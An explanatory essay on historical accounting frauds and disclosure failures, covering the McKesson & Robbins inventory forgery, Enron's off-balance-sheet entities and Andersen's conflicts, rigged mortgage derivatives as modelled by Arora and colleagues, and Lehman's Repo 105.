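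Late in 1938 Thompson found that the company's insurance did not cover the crude drugs, according to Time's *Drug Mystery*. Musica told him that W. W. Smith insured them, so Thompson looked into W. W. Smith and found Dun & Bradstreet reports in the company's files that put the agent's assets at $6 million to $7 million. He took copies to Dun & Bradstreet, which told him they were forgeries. George Musica had given the same reports to Price Waterhouse.

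Thompson then made inquiries in Montreal and later in Liverpool. In each city he was told that W. W. Smith did most of its business in the other, and bankers in both had never heard of it. At its Brooklyn office he found the names of both W. W. Smith and Manning on the door, and Arthur Musica was inside, drunk. The warehouses turned out to be mailing addresses, one of which was a stenographer's.

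On 5 December 1938 Thompson told Musica that he was taking the matter to the executive committee. The New York Stock Exchange stopped trading in the shares the next day, while Price Waterhouse's senior partner was still assuring the committee that the accounts were in order. On 15 December police used old fingerprints to identify Coster as Musica, and he shot himself the following day as federal agents arrived at his house. Time reported that his brothers pleaded guilty after a postal inspector found ledgers in Musica's handwriting in a shed near the Bridgeport plant. Price Waterhouse returned more than $550,000 in fees.

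Thompson succeeded by asking simple questions whose answers the Musicas could not forge. They could satisfy the auditors with forged papers, but they could not produce the cash he asked for, and Arthur could not reply on behalf of Dun & Bradstreet. Even as the company's treasurer, Thompson needed about a year to find the truth, and an ordinary shareholder could not have asked for the company's files.

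### What auditors had to do afterward

The scandal shocked a public that had expected much more of auditors. In January 1939 the Institute's secretary, Carey (1939), told accountants in Pittsburgh that people had thought a certified public accountant was an "infallible superman". Some companies lost faith in accountants altogether. Time reported that the distiller Schenley hired engineers to check that its $44 million of stock existed.

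The American Institute of Accountants adopted new procedures in May 1939 and issued a revised text in October, which appears in *Statements on auditing procedure, no. 1-24* (1948). If stock was material, auditors now had to attend the count when practicable and reasonable, and satisfy themselves that the company was counting properly. If receivables were a significant share of assets, auditors had to confirm them with customers, again when practicable and reasonable. The Institute warned that the extra work would cost companies money and would not make auditors expert appraisers of goods.

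The SEC welcomed these steps and decided not to write detailed audit procedures of its own. But it was unhappy that Musica or his comptroller had appointed the auditors each year with little involvement from the board. It recommended that a committee of directors from outside management nominate the auditors and that shareholders elect them.

Letters to customers would probably have exposed Musica. He had used the names of real companies, and if the auditors had written to their true addresses, the companies would have replied that they owed McKesson nothing.

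The rule on stock would have been less effective against this fraud. Until 1935 the crude drugs were supposedly in Bridgeport, where an auditor at the count would have found them missing. After that they were supposedly with the Canadian suppliers. For goods held by outsiders, the new rules accepted a written confirmation from the holder, and Price Waterhouse had received one every year from Arthur Musica. If the amount was significant, as it was at McKesson, the auditor also had to make "supplementary inquiries", but the Institute did not specify them. An auditor who traveled to a warehouse would have found a stenographer instead of drugs, but one who only asked for a credit report on the suppliers might have received another forgery.

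Auditors can be fooled even when they inspect the stock. *Fraud isnt likely to disappear* (Financial Post, 2012) treats the salad oil swindle of the 1960s as a sequel to McKesson. Anthony DeAngelis's auditors knew they had to check stock physically, but he filled storage tanks mostly with water and floated oil on top.

Confirmation has a similar weakness. If Musica had invented his customers as well as his suppliers, Arthur could have answered the auditors' letters to both. An auditor can often expose an invented firm by checking its address, its bank and its owners. Those checks help much less when a real customer or warehouse keeper has agreed to lie, because the firm exists and the reply comes from the right address.

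## Enron, 1997 to 2001: transactions built to fit the accounting rules

Enron, an energy company based in Houston, was the seventh-largest listed company in the United States when it filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001. Less than a month earlier, it had admitted overstating its profits and understating its debts since 1997. Many of the errors involved partnerships that its own finance staff ran. Unlike Musica's Canadian suppliers, which were only mailing addresses, these partnerships had contracts and bank accounts, and one had about 50 outside investors. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had helped design many of the deals. An auditor could have confirmed that almost every document was genuine and still have approved accounts that were badly wrong.

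*Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), which Enron's board commissioned, is the most detailed early account. William Powers, a law school dean, and Raymond Troubh joined the board only after the events. Herbert Winokur had chaired the board's finance committee throughout, so he took no part in the passages that judge the directors. Their lawyers reviewed more than 430,000 pages and interviewed over 65 people, but could not compel anyone to talk. Andrew Fastow, the chief financial officer at the center of the affair, refused to answer most questions. Andersen showed them some of its working papers but made none of its staff available.

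A spokesman for Andersen, Enron's auditor, called the conclusions of the committee of Enron directors "extremely self-serving", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Internal Report Cites Extensive Abuse at Enron*. The committee did have a motive to blame Andersen, but it also blamed the board that had appointed it.

### The 3% test

In the 1990s Enron expanded from pipelines into energy trading, foreign power plants and broadband. Many of these investments would bring in little cash for their first few years. Borrowing to pay for them would have threatened the credit rating Enron needed for its trading business, and issuing shares would have reduced earnings per share. Enron instead put assets into separate entities that could borrow in their own names. By October 2000, affiliates outside Enron's balance sheet held about $27 billion of the $60 billion in assets it counted as its own, according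 to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002).

A company normally has to consolidate any entity it controls, which means including that entity's assets and debts in its own financial statements. Many of Enron's affiliates were special purpose entities (SPEs), legal entities set up for a narrow task such as owning one building. The rules presumed that a sponsor would consolidate its SPE unless the SPE passed two tests:

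- An independent owner had to invest equity worth at least 3% of the SPE's assets and keep it at risk throughout the transaction.
- That owner also had to control the SPE.

Suppose an SPE buys a $100 million power plant with $97 million of debt and $3 million from an independent investor who controls the SPE. The sponsor can leave the $97 million off its balance sheet, even if it has guaranteed the debt. If the investor puts in only $2 million, or if someone has promised to refund the $3 million, the sponsor must show all of the debt. SEC staff regarded 3% as a minimum that would not always be enough, but in practice the people designing these deals treated it as a target.

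### Chewco: $6.6 million short

In 1993 Enron and CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, set up a $500 million investment partnership called JEDI. CalPERS contributed $250 million in cash and Enron contributed $250 million of its own shares. Because the two controlled JEDI jointly, Enron did not have to consolidate it.

In 1997 Enron wanted CalPERS to invest in a larger partnership, and offered to buy out CalPERS's share of JEDI for $383 million. If Enron had bought the share itself, it would have had to consolidate JEDI. To avoid that, it needed a new partner, and Fastow offered to run one, called Chewco. Enron's lawyers told him that his role would have to appear in the proxy statement, which shareholders receive before they vote. Michael Kopper, who worked for Fastow and was too junior for that rule to apply, ran Chewco instead.

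Enron could not find an outside investor for Chewco. At the end of December 1997 the money came from these sources:

| Source of money | Amount | Outside equity at risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Loan from Barclays, guaranteed by Enron | $240 million | No |
| Advance from JEDI itself | $132 million | No |
| Barclays "equity loans" to two companies that owned part of Chewco | $11.4 million | At best, the part without collateral |
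| Kopper and a friend | $125,000 | Doubtful, since Kopper worked for Enron |

The last two rows add up to $11.5 million, or 3% of the total. The paperwork for the equity loans called interest "yield" so that Barclays could treat the money as a loan while Enron treated it as equity. This was fairly common at the time, and on its own the arrangement might have satisfied the accounting rules. But Barclays also wanted security, so JEDI put $6.6 million in cash into reserve accounts pledged to the bank. Barclays could not lose that part of its money, so at most $4.9 million, or about 1.3% of the total, was at risk.

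Chewco was therefore $6.6 million short of the equity it needed and failed the test from the start. Enron should have consolidated both Chewco and JEDI, because JEDI's treatment depended on Chewco's. Doing so would have added $711 million to the debt Enron reported for 1997.

Powers and colleagues could not determine why this happened, since Enron had every reason to get the structure right. Andersen's chief executive told Congress that his firm knew in 1997 that a large bank had supplied the $11.4 million but did not know about the cash collateral. Andersen's papers show that it traced the larger payment from JEDI that funded the collateral, but not whether it saw where the money went next. If Andersen's account is true, Chewco was partly an ordinary case of a company withholding a document. A letter asking Barclays what security it held would probably have exposed the problem. Enron's staff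 reviewed the file in late October 2001, after press reports, and found the papers within days or weeks.

Kopper and his friend received more than $10 million on their $125,000 investment in Chewco when Enron bought them out in 2001. Kopper had also collected about $2 million in fees for work that nobody could identify.

### Fastow on both sides of the table

In 1999 the board allowed Fastow to run two partnerships, LJM1 and LJM2, that would do business with Enron. He was responsible for Enron's finances while managing partnerships that profited when Enron accepted a bad price. The partnerships made more than 20 deals with Enron in two years.

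Some were sales of assets that Enron wanted off its books before a reporting date. On 21 December 1999, for example, it sold LJM2 a 75% stake in a Polish power plant for $30 million and recorded a gain of about $16 million. Three months later Enron and an affiliate bought out LJM2 for $31.9 million, giving LJM2 an annual return of about 25%. Enron bought back five of the seven assets it sold to the partnerships in the second half of 1999. The partnerships made a profit on every one, even when the asset seemed to have lost value.

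A buyer that is sure of getting its money back with a profit has really made a loan. Powers and colleagues found some evidence that Enron had promised to protect LJM from loss in three of these deals, although they thought innocent explanations were possible. At the 2006 trial of Enron's former chief executives Kenneth Lay and Jeffrey Skilling, Fastow later testified that he had kept a handwritten list of secret guarantees.

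LJM1's first deal concerned shares in Rhythms NetConnections, an internet company. Enron had paid $10 million for shares that were worth about $300 million by May 1999, but it could not sell them until the end of the year. LJM1 set up an SPE that promised to buy the shares at a fixed price, which would protect Enron if they fell. This promise was a liability of about $104 million, and to cover it the SPE had $3.75 million in cash and Enron shares worth about $80 million. Its liabilities therefore exceeded its assets by roughly $20 million at the start, and it is hard to see how it could have had equity of 3%. Andersen nevertheless concluded that it met the 3% requirement, and admitted the error in 2001.

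Chewco and this SPE led to the restatement that Enron announced in November 2001:

| | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net income first reported | $105 million | $703 million | $893 million | $979 million |
| Reduction in net income | $28 million | $133 million | $248 million | $99 million |
| Increase in reported debt | $711 million | $561 million | $685 million | $628 million |

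Enron's restatement removed more than a quarter of the profit it had reported for 1997 and for 1999. The table does not include the profits from Enron's largest deals with LJM2, which used four vehicles known as the Raptors.

### The Raptors: a hedge with itself

A hedge is a deal that pays out when an investment loses value. A company normally buys one from a bank or another outsider that can afford the loss. By 2000 Enron held many investments that had risen sharply, and it had to report every later fall in their value as a loss. Few outsiders would have insured such large and hard-to-sell holdings at a reasonable price, so Enron created its own insurers and funded them mainly with Enron stock.

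Suppose Enron has an investment worth $300 million. It gives a vehicle 4 million of its own shares, priced at $50 each, and the vehicle promises to cover any fall in the investment's value. The vehicle's only assets are those Enron shares, worth $200 million.

| Fall in the investment | Enron share price | Value of the vehicle's shares | What it can pay | Loss left for Enron to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
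| $120 million | $50 | $200 million | $120 million | None |
| $120 million | $25 | $100 million | $100 million | $20 million |
| $200 million | $20 | $80 million | $80 million | $120 million |

In the top row, Enron's income statement shows a loss of $120 million and a matching gain, so profit is unchanged. But the vehicle pays with shares that came from Enron, whereas a bank would have paid with its own money, so Enron's shareholders are no better off than if the vehicle had never made the promise. In the lower rows, the investment and Enron's shares fall together. The vehicle then runs out of assets, and the loss returns to Enron's accounts when the company is already in trouble. The real Raptors were weaker than this example because they also owed Enron money for the shares.

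The first Raptor used an SPE called Talon, which Enron set up in April 2000 with shares and share contracts worth $537 million at market prices. LJM2 supplied $30 million to satisfy the 3% test. Enron then paid Talon $41 million for an option to sell it Enron shares, in effect a bet that Enron's share price would fall. By early August, before it had hedged anything, Talon had passed $41 million on to LJM2, returning the partnership's whole investment plus an $11 million profit.

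The accountants treated the $41 million as profit earned on LJM2's investment rather than as repayment of it, so they could still count the original $30 million as equity at risk. Fastow later told LJM2's investors that their return did not depend on how the hedges performed.

Once LJM2 had its money back, it had little reason to object to terms that suited Enron. The hedging contracts were dated 3 August 2000, although documents indicate that the parties agreed to many or all of them in mid-September. Shares in Avici Systems, one of the hedged companies, reached a record $162.50 on 3 August and had fallen to about $95 by mid-September. The earlier date let Enron offset almost $75 million of losses that had already happened.

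Another Raptor protected Enron against a fall in the shares of The New Power Company, which Enron had created. This Raptor's main asset was New Power stock, so a fall in the share price increased what it owed Enron and reduced its ability to pay. New Power went public in October 2000 at $21 a share, and its stock was below $10 by mid-November.

The effect on Enron's reported results was very large:

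| Quarter | Pre-tax earnings reported | Without the Raptors |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2000 | $364 million | $295 million |
| Fourth quarter of 2000 | $286 million | −$176 million |
| First quarter of 2001 | $536 million | $281 million |
| Second quarter of 2001 | $530 million | $490 million |
| Third quarter of 2001, before the cost of closing the Raptors | −$210 million | −$461 million |
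| Total | $1,506 million | $429 million |

Enron's Raptor vehicles hid nearly $1 billion of investment losses, and interest brought their total contribution to reported earnings to about $1.1 billion. In March 2001, two of the vehicles were about $500 million short. Enron avoided reporting most of that loss by using the stronger vehicles to support the weaker ones and adding contracts for about $800 million more of its stock. It abandoned the arrangement in September, and on 16 October it announced a $544 million after-tax charge and a $1.2 billion reduction in shareholders' equity.

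Most of the equity reduction corrected a more basic mistake. Enron had issued stock and stock contracts to the Raptors in return for IOUs and wrongly recorded the IOUs as a $1 billion increase in its equity.

### An auditor reviewing its own advice

Andersen already knew about the Raptors because its accountants had worked on them from the beginning. Between 1997 and 2001, it billed Enron $5.7 million for advice on Chewco and the LJM deals, on top of its audit fees. In 2000, it earned about $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for other services.

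Robert Jaedicke, who chaired the board's audit committee, defended this arrangement to the Senate, saying that Enron paid Andersen well to be involved early so that the difficult accounting judgments would be made properly. That is a good reason to consult an accountant before signing an unusual contract. But when the same firm audits the result, a partner who finds a flaw must tell the client that the firm's own paid advice was wrong. The fees show that Enron's shareholders had no accountant free of this conflict to judge the Raptors, though they do not prove that anyone at Andersen sold an opinion.

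Andersen's staff knew that the accounting was risky. Documents quoted by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations show that Andersen put Enron in its "Maximum" risk category in 1999 and 2000, citing "Form over substance transactions" among its reasons. On 5 February 2001, 14 senior partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. They considered Fastow's conflict of interest and how much of Enron's income depended on LJM, and decided to keep the client. A week later the partner in charge of the audit told Enron's audit committee that Andersen would give a clean opinion. Powers and colleagues found no evidence that he or his colleague mentioned the concerns about LJM.

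Specialists at Andersen may have been more cautious than its Houston team. In December 2000 the Houston team approved an arrangement that let the Raptors guarantee each other for 45 days, just long enough to avoid a loss in the annual accounts. According to a memo from that month, the team had consulted two partners in Chicago. According to an amended version dated October 2001, those partners had advised against the accounting treatment. Andersen collapsed in 2002, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed that year, banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit.

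### A board that relied on other people's checks

The Senate investigators concluded that the board let Fastow run LJM with few questions. Powers and colleagues write that the directors discussed his conflict of interest at length and adopted a series of controls. Both accounts can be true, because the directors recognized the danger but did little to find out whether the controls worked.

The chief accounting officer and the chief risk officer were supposed to review every deal. The accounting officer mostly checked that the right people had signed, and some of the buybacks may never have reached either man. Approval forms came with the boxes already ticked. The audit committee's annual review of all the LJM deals took 10 to 15 minutes.

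Nobody required Fastow to disclose how much he was earning from LJM. He had told directors that it took him about three hours a week, and they expected his pay to be modest. In October 2000 the finance committee asked for a review of his pay, but none seems to have taken place until newspapers raised the subject a year later. He had made more than $30 million. In one deal, his family foundation turned $25,000 into $4.5 million in about two months.

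Greater expertise on the board might not have helped. Jaedicke was a former dean of Stanford's business school and a former accounting professor. The directors also had clear signs of what the Raptors were for. When the finance committee considered the first one, the corporate secretary wrote in her notes: "Does not transfer economic risk but transfers P&L volatility." A real hedge would have transferred economic risk. The presentation listed "accounting scrutiny" as a risk and Andersen's review as the reassurance.

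The directors replied that management and Andersen had concealed the problems from them, and they were partly right. Fastow told them in May 2000 that LJM2 expected to earn about 18% a year, but five months later he showed his own investors a figure of 51%. The list of deals that the audit committee received in 2001 left out the buybacks, and directors did not hear about the $500 million shortfall in the Raptors.

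These checks depended on each other, although they looked independent. Andersen's approval and the two officers' reviews reassured the board. The officers relied on the business units to negotiate hard, but Fastow could pressure employees who did. Jeffrey McMahon, the treasurer, told Skilling in March 2000 that he was negotiating against his own boss, according to McMahon's notes. Skilling remembered the conversation as being about pay. McMahon soon moved to another job, and his successor, Ben Glisan, had just made about $1 million from a $5,800 stake in one of Fastow's side investments.

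Sherron Watkins, an accountant who worked for Fastow, warned Lay in August 2001 that Enron might "implode in a wave of accounting scandals". Lay had the company's usual law firm, Vinson & Elkins, investigate her warning, although the firm had worked on the deals in question. Enron and the firm agreed that the review would not question Andersen's accounting advice. On 15 October the lawyers reported that the facts did not justify a wider independent investigation. The next day, Enron announced its losses on the Raptors.

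### Was the truth in the footnotes?

Investors saw none of these internal warnings, but they had Enron's filings. In *Open Secrets* (2007), a New Yorker essay, Malcolm Gladwell argued that the filings contained most of what investors needed to know. He distinguished a puzzle, which someone can solve by finding a missing fact, from a mystery, which requires better judgment about facts already available. He considered Enron a mystery because it had disclosed its side deals and hardly anyone had understood them.

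Gladwell's main examples are a reporter, Jonathan Weil of The Wall Street Journal, and a short seller, Jim Chanos. Weil studied Enron's public reports in 2000 and found that much of its profit came from estimated future gains on long-term energy contracts, money that Enron had not yet received. Enron executives flew to Dallas and answered his questions. Chanos read Weil's article and then Enron's filings, and began selling the company's shares short in November 2000.

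Critics reply that Enron withheld the facts that mattered most. Powers and colleagues compared the filings with Enron's internal records, and their findings give each side something:

| Subject | What readers could find | What Enron left out |
|---|---|---|
| Fastow's role | Proxy statements named him as head of LJM's general partner | How much he earned |
| Asset sales to LJM | Total values and brief descriptions | That some later purchases from LJM were buybacks |
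| The Raptors | About $500 million of revenue in 2000 that offset falls in investments | That two of them paid LJM2 $82 million before hedging anything |
| Options on Enron's shares | Enron paid $123 million for options on 21.7 million shares | That the options would pay off if the shares fell |

Gladwell is right that the LJM partnerships were not secret. A careful reader of the 2000 annual report could see that a large part of Enron's profit came from deals with a partnership that one of its executives ran, and that Enron's own stock supported those deals. That was enough reason to sell the shares. Powers and colleagues note that while the market was rising, analysts and investors generally ignored the fact that Fastow was both an Enron executive and the head of the partnerships.

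But they also call the disclosures "obtuse". From mid-2000 the notes to the accounts referred to LJM only as "the Related Party" and to Fastow as "a senior officer". Enron claimed that the terms of its deals with LJM were comparable to those that unrelated parties would have agreed. Someone had written "need positive evidence" beside this claim on a draft, but the investigators found no sign that anyone had checked it. Even after months of work with access to Enron's records, the investigators could not tell which transactions some of the notes described, so it is hard to blame ordinary readers' confusion on a lack of skill.

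Weil's article is also weaker evidence for Gladwell's view than it appears. It dealt with energy contracts, not the partnerships, so it shows that outsiders could doubt Enron's profits but not that they could have worked out the true figures. Chanos told Congress in 2002 that his team had read the notes on related parties repeatedly and could not determine how the deals affected Enron's finances. He could make money without knowing this because a short seller only has to conclude that the price is too high, whereas a bank deciding how much to lend needs to know how much the company owes.

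Even the most skilled reader could not have discovered the cash collateral behind Chewco, because it appeared only in private agreements. Gladwell's argument therefore works fairly well for the Raptors but fails for Chewco, which accounted for all of the debt in the restatement. Weil and Chanos also stand out partly because they were right. Other reporters and short sellers find suspicious footnotes in companies that turn out to be sound, and an investor in 2000 could not have known whom to believe.

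Unravelling depends on investors penalizing firms that stay silent. Enron also avoided this penalty because the notes to its financial statements were long enough to look like disclosure, though they left out the purpose of the deals and much of their effect. Skeptical investors could have assumed the worst about anything unclear, but many trusted Andersen's audit opinion instead.

### Rules or principles

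Enron's collapse revived an old argument over whether accounting standards should be written as rules or principles. A rule sets a precise threshold, such as the 3% test, while a principle requires accountants to judge the economic substance of a deal and report it.

Critics of rules-based accounting said that US standards had encouraged the abuse by setting thresholds that specialists could design transactions around. A handwritten note from 1997, apparently by Glisan, listed "minimization of 3rd party capital" among Chewco's unusual features. David Tweedie, who chaired the International Accounting Standards Board, told the US Senate in February 2002 that companies and auditors should have to consider whether their accounting fits the underlying principle. The international standards already required companies to consolidate an SPE if they controlled it in substance, and set no fixed percentage.

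A survey of auditors published in 2002 by Mark Nelson, John Elliott and Robin Tarpley supports part of this criticism. When the standards were precise, managers were more likely to manipulate earnings by structuring transactions, and auditors were less likely to make them correct the result.

However, Enron is a poor example of a company that misled people while following the rules. Chewco and the Rhythms SPE failed the 3% test, and the Raptors probably did too, since LJM2 had already taken its money out. The legal scholar William Bratton made this objection in 2003, and added that principles depend on auditors who are willing to refuse a client. Andersen had shown little sign of that willingness. An auditor applying a precise rule can at least cite the number when refusing a client.

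When accountants looked again at Chewco in 2001, it clearly failed the 3% test for SPEs, and Enron had to restate its accounts. The other SPE test, control, required judgment. Powers and colleagues examined in detail whether Fastow controlled LJM1 and LJM2, and concluded that the accounting standards did not clearly settle the question.

In *United States v. Simon*, a 1969 case cited by the Senate investigators, a federal appeals court had already held that following accounting rules was evidence of good faith but not conclusive proof of it. The critical question was whether the statements as a whole presented the company's position fairly. Auditors who applied that test could have rejected the Raptors without any new standard.

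In 2003 the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes US accounting standards, replaced the 3% test with FIN 46, a rule based on who would bear an entity's losses or receive its gains. The party that bore most of the expected losses generally had to consolidate the entity. If the earlier SPE, with $3 million of outside equity and $97 million of debt guaranteed by the sponsor, were likely to lose $10 million, the investor would lose $3 million and the sponsor would pay the other $7 million. The sponsor would therefore have to consolidate the SPE and show its debt. Under the same approach, Enron would have had to consolidate the Raptors because it bore nearly all the risk. Each gain on a hedge would then have cancelled against the vehicle's matching loss.

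FIN 46 still set a threshold at half of an entity's expected losses. Before the 2008 financial crisis, some banks sold outsiders small notes that absorbed just over half of the losses the banks' models predicted, which kept much larger entities off their balance sheets. In 2009 the board replaced the calculation with a judgment about which party has both the power to direct an entity's most important activities and a potentially significant share of its losses or gains.

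## Mortgage securities and Lehman Brothers: disclosure too complex to use

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks sold investors huge amounts of securities backed by home loans, along with long documents describing what was in them. Many buyers still misjudged the risk badly, and their mistakes did not depend on forged documents. Lehman Brothers, an investment bank with large holdings of property debt, misled investors more simply, also without relying on forgery. It took as much as $50 billion of assets off its balance sheet for about a week around each reporting date.

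### Pools and tranches

A mortgage-backed security gives investors a share of the payments on a pool of home loans. The bank that assembles the pool usually divides the payments into tranches. The senior tranche collects first, and the junior tranche absorbs the first losses.

*Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2011) uses the example of 100 mortgages that each pay $1 million, or nothing if the borrower defaults. The senior tranche collects the first $80 million. If each loan has a 10% chance of default and the defaults are independent, the senior tranche loses money only about one time in 1,200.

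Tranches also protect a buyer who knows less than the bank. If the true default rate is 15%, the average payout falls by $5 million for the whole pool but by only about $150,000 for the senior tranche. (The article puts the chance of full payment in this case at roughly 99.9%, but its own assumptions give about 93%.) A bank that keeps the junior tranche shows some confidence in the loans, because it will bear the first losses.

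All this depends on the defaults being independent. Suppose instead that 5% of borrowers default in nine cases out of ten, and 55% default in the tenth, when house prices fall across the country. The average default rate is still 10%, but one time in ten the pool pays about $45 million and the senior tranche loses about $35 million.

A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) repackages other debts, often the riskier tranches of mortgage securities, into new tranches. Zuckerman's *Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives* (2010) puts CDO sales in 2006 at more than $500 billion. Suppose a bank builds a CDO from 100 middle tranches, each collecting the payments between $80 million and $90 million from a different mortgage pool. The same fall in house prices would wipe out all 100 tranches and the CDO's own senior tranche, even though the CDO looks diversified.

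### Bad loans hidden in public documents

Buyers who assumed that defaults were independent had the wrong model. Arora and colleagues, in their full working paper (2012), show that buyers could be harmed even with the right one. In the paper's model, buyers know the odds of default and can see which loans are in which product. Only the seller knows which groups of loans are "lemons", certain to default, and the seller decides which products to put them in.

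Suppose a seller builds 1,000 products of 100 loans each, drawn from 5,000 groups of 20 similar loans. For simplicity, assume that good loans default half the time. Each product pays a fixed sum if 65 or fewer of its loans default, and nothing otherwise. One hundred of the groups are lemons, containing 2,000 bad loans in total.

| Where the seller puts the bad loans | Bad loans in each affected product | Products likely to fail |
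|---|---|---|
| There are none | 0 | About 1 |
| Evenly across all 1,000 products | 2 | About 2 |
| In 50 chosen products | 40 | About 45 |

The seller profits because it pays out less on the products while the loans earn the same in total. Arora and colleagues call the rigged products booby traps.

With numbers this small, a computer would detect the rigging, because two honestly built products would have about 2 loan groups in common, while two rigged ones would have about 17. But rigging a larger product takes a smaller share of bad loans. In a product with 10,000 loans, the number of defaults usually stays within 100 or so of its average, so about 400 bad loans, or 4% of the product instead of 40%, have much the same effect. The overlaps between rigged products then become hard to tell from chance. A buyer with unlimited computing power could check every possible set of lemon groups,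 but even the small example has about 10<sup>211</sup> sets of 100 groups.

The result depends on an assumption about a problem in computer science. Draw a dot for each product and each loan group, and a line wherever a product contains a loan from a group. A trap is a dense subgraph, a cluster of products and groups with more lines between them than chance would produce. Arora and colleagues assume that, for certain sizes of market and trap, no algorithm with a practical running time can reliably distinguish a random graph from one with a planted cluster. ("Practical" here means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.)

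This assumption was unproven but consistent with the best algorithms known in 2012, and it was nearly the strongest version those algorithms allowed. A better algorithm would reduce the damage a seller could do undetected. The result also describes what happens as markets grow, so it does not show that any particular set of CDOs sold in 2006 was impossible to check.

The damage depends heavily on the type of product. Take a market with four times as many loan groups as products and 1,600 loans in each product. Ignoring constant factors, the formulas of Arora and colleagues give these costs of hidden lemons, as a percentage of the cost when the seller simply sells the loans:

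| Product | Honestly built | With a trap |
|---|---|---|
| Pays a fixed sum or nothing | 10% | 200% |
| Ordinary senior tranche | 0.25% | 5% |

The paper's claim that derivatives can make the lemon problem worse than it would be without them therefore applies to the all-or-nothing products. A trap makes ordinary tranches 20 times as costly, but they still protect buyers better than buying the loans directly. The most vulnerable product in the paper is an all-or-nothing CDO built from other all-or-nothing CDOs, where a trap can destroy nearly all its value.

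Honest sellers also lose money, because buyers assume there is a trap when they cannot rule one out. In one illustrative calculation, a seller who needs cash loses about 6.2% of the assets' full value by selling without derivatives. Using derivatives that buyers can check reduces the loss to 2.3%, while using ones they cannot check raises it to 8.5%.

In some versions of the model, buyers could not prove the tampering even after losing their money, so the tampering would be hard to find in historical data. Arora and colleagues do not show that any bank tampered with its securities in this way, and they accept that faulty models were probably to blame for the crisis.

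The best-known accusation of rigging involved a much simpler method. In 2010 the SEC alleged that Goldman Sachs had let Paulson, a hedge fund betting against a CDO called Abacus, help choose the mortgages behind it. Two European banks that did not know this lost almost $1 billion, and one sentence about Paulson's role would have warned them. Goldman paid $550 million to settle and acknowledged that its marketing material had been incomplete.

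### Designing products that a seller cannot rig

David Zuckerman, a computer scientist, answered that sellers could use products designed to prevent a trap. Searching an arbitrary graph for clusters may be infeasible, but mathematicians can construct graphs called expanders and prove that they contain none. A regulator could make sellers use such a graph as a template, or sellers might adopt one to attract buyers. The seller would still decide which loans go in which slots, and the buyer would only need to check that the products match the template.

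Suppose each loan group appears in 20 products and 50 groups are lemons, so lemons fill 1,000 slots. The template guarantees that any 50 groups appear in at least 950 different products. At least 900 products must then contain exactly one lemon group, wherever the seller puts the lemons, so the seller can cluster few of them in the same products. Under Zuckerman's bound, the seller's choice of slots can change the total value of the senior tranches by at most a tenth of the lemons' total cost.

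Making the seller shuffle the loans at random would be less reliable, because the seller could try many shuffles and keep the most profitable one. Zuckerman's method also works when defaults depend on common conditions such as the housing market. However, he left for future work the cases where CDOs are built from other CDOs and where good loans differ in risk. His method works only if each loan group appears in fairly few products, and buyers still bear the ordinary cost of not knowing which loans are bad.

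### Would better disclosure have been enough?

Legal scholars had been debating a broader version of this problem since Enron. In *Rethinking the Disclosure Paradigm in a World of Complexity* (2004), Steven Schwarcz argued that some transactions are so complex that too few investors can understand them in time for prices to reflect the facts. He concluded that disclosure was not enough for such deals and that the law should also restrict managers' conflicts of interest in them.

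Securities law relies on companies to observe their own business and describe it to investors. Hu (2012), in *Innovation, “Pure Information,” and the SEC Disclosure Paradigm*, argues that this can fail because words, accounts and risk statistics may be too crude to describe the business, or because the company may not understand it. He applies both points to JPMorgan, where a trading unit was running up losses in 2012 that eventually exceeded $6 billion.

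Hu's main remedy is to let investors download the underlying data, although they would then lose the company's own analysis. If that fails too, he suggests simplifying the business, or asking whether a bank that is "too complex to depict" is also "too complex to exist".

Others trust technology more. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Can Technology Solve Information Overload and Complexity in Securities Disclosure?* (2017) examines SEC programs that make companies publish data in a form computers can read, including details of each loan in a pool. *Disclosure 2.0*, the longer article on the same subject, raises the possibility of making companies' risk models open-source. Brown (2025), in *Revisiting (Again) “Truth in Securities Revisited”*, wants companies to disclose more kinds of information and the system to include comparative data.

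Readable loan data would have helped investors avoid the most damaging mistake, which was accepting a bank's assumption that defaults were independent. They could have tested what a 20% fall in house prices would do to a pool. But the data would not prevent the booby trap, because the buyers in that model already have the full list of loans. A rule about how sellers build the products, such as Zuckerman's template, has a better chance of preventing it.

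CLS Blue Sky Blog also criticizes Schwarcz and Hu for downplaying the possibility that issuers make products complicated on purpose. But investors cannot simply treat complexity as a sign of bad news, as they treat silence in the unravelling argument. *Strategic complexity in disclosure* (2022) presents a model in which managers publish complex reports when the news is either very good or very bad.

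### Lehman's quarter-end sales

Lehman's accounting device, known inside the bank as Repo 105, was easy to understand, but the bank did not tell investors about it. Anton Valukas, the lawyer whom the bankruptcy court appointed to examine Lehman's September 2008 collapse, devoted a volume of his report to it.

Investment banks often borrow for a few days through repurchase agreements, or repos. The bank hands over bonds for cash and promises to buy them back at a slightly higher price. Accountants normally treat this as a loan, so the bonds and the debt both stay on the balance sheet. In a Repo 105, Lehman handed over at least $105 of bonds for each $100 of cash, which was more than lenders usually required. Lehman argued that the cash would not be enough to replace the bonds, so it had given up control of them and could record a sale. It then used the cash to repay other debts.

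The effect is clearest on a simplified balance sheet, in billions of dollars:

| | Before | After the "sale" | After repaying other debts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds and other assets | 350 | 297.5 | 297.5 |
| Cash from the deal | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Recorded value of the right to buy the bonds back | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Total assets | 350 | 350 | 300 |
| Reported debt | 325 | 325 | 275 |
| Shareholders' equity | 25 | 25 | 25 |
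| Leverage (assets ÷ equity) | 14 | 14 | 12 |

The bank still owes $325 billion, because it must pay $50 billion to get the bonds back, but its accounts show only $275 billion. Lehman usually bought the bonds back after seven to ten days with newly borrowed money.

Valukas (2010), in *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner*, gives the effect on Lehman's net leverage, a ratio that left out some of its assets:

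| Quarter ending | Repo 105 | Net leverage reported | Without Repo 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | $38.6 billion | 16.1 | 17.8 |
| February 2008 | $49.1 billion | 15.4 | 17.3 |
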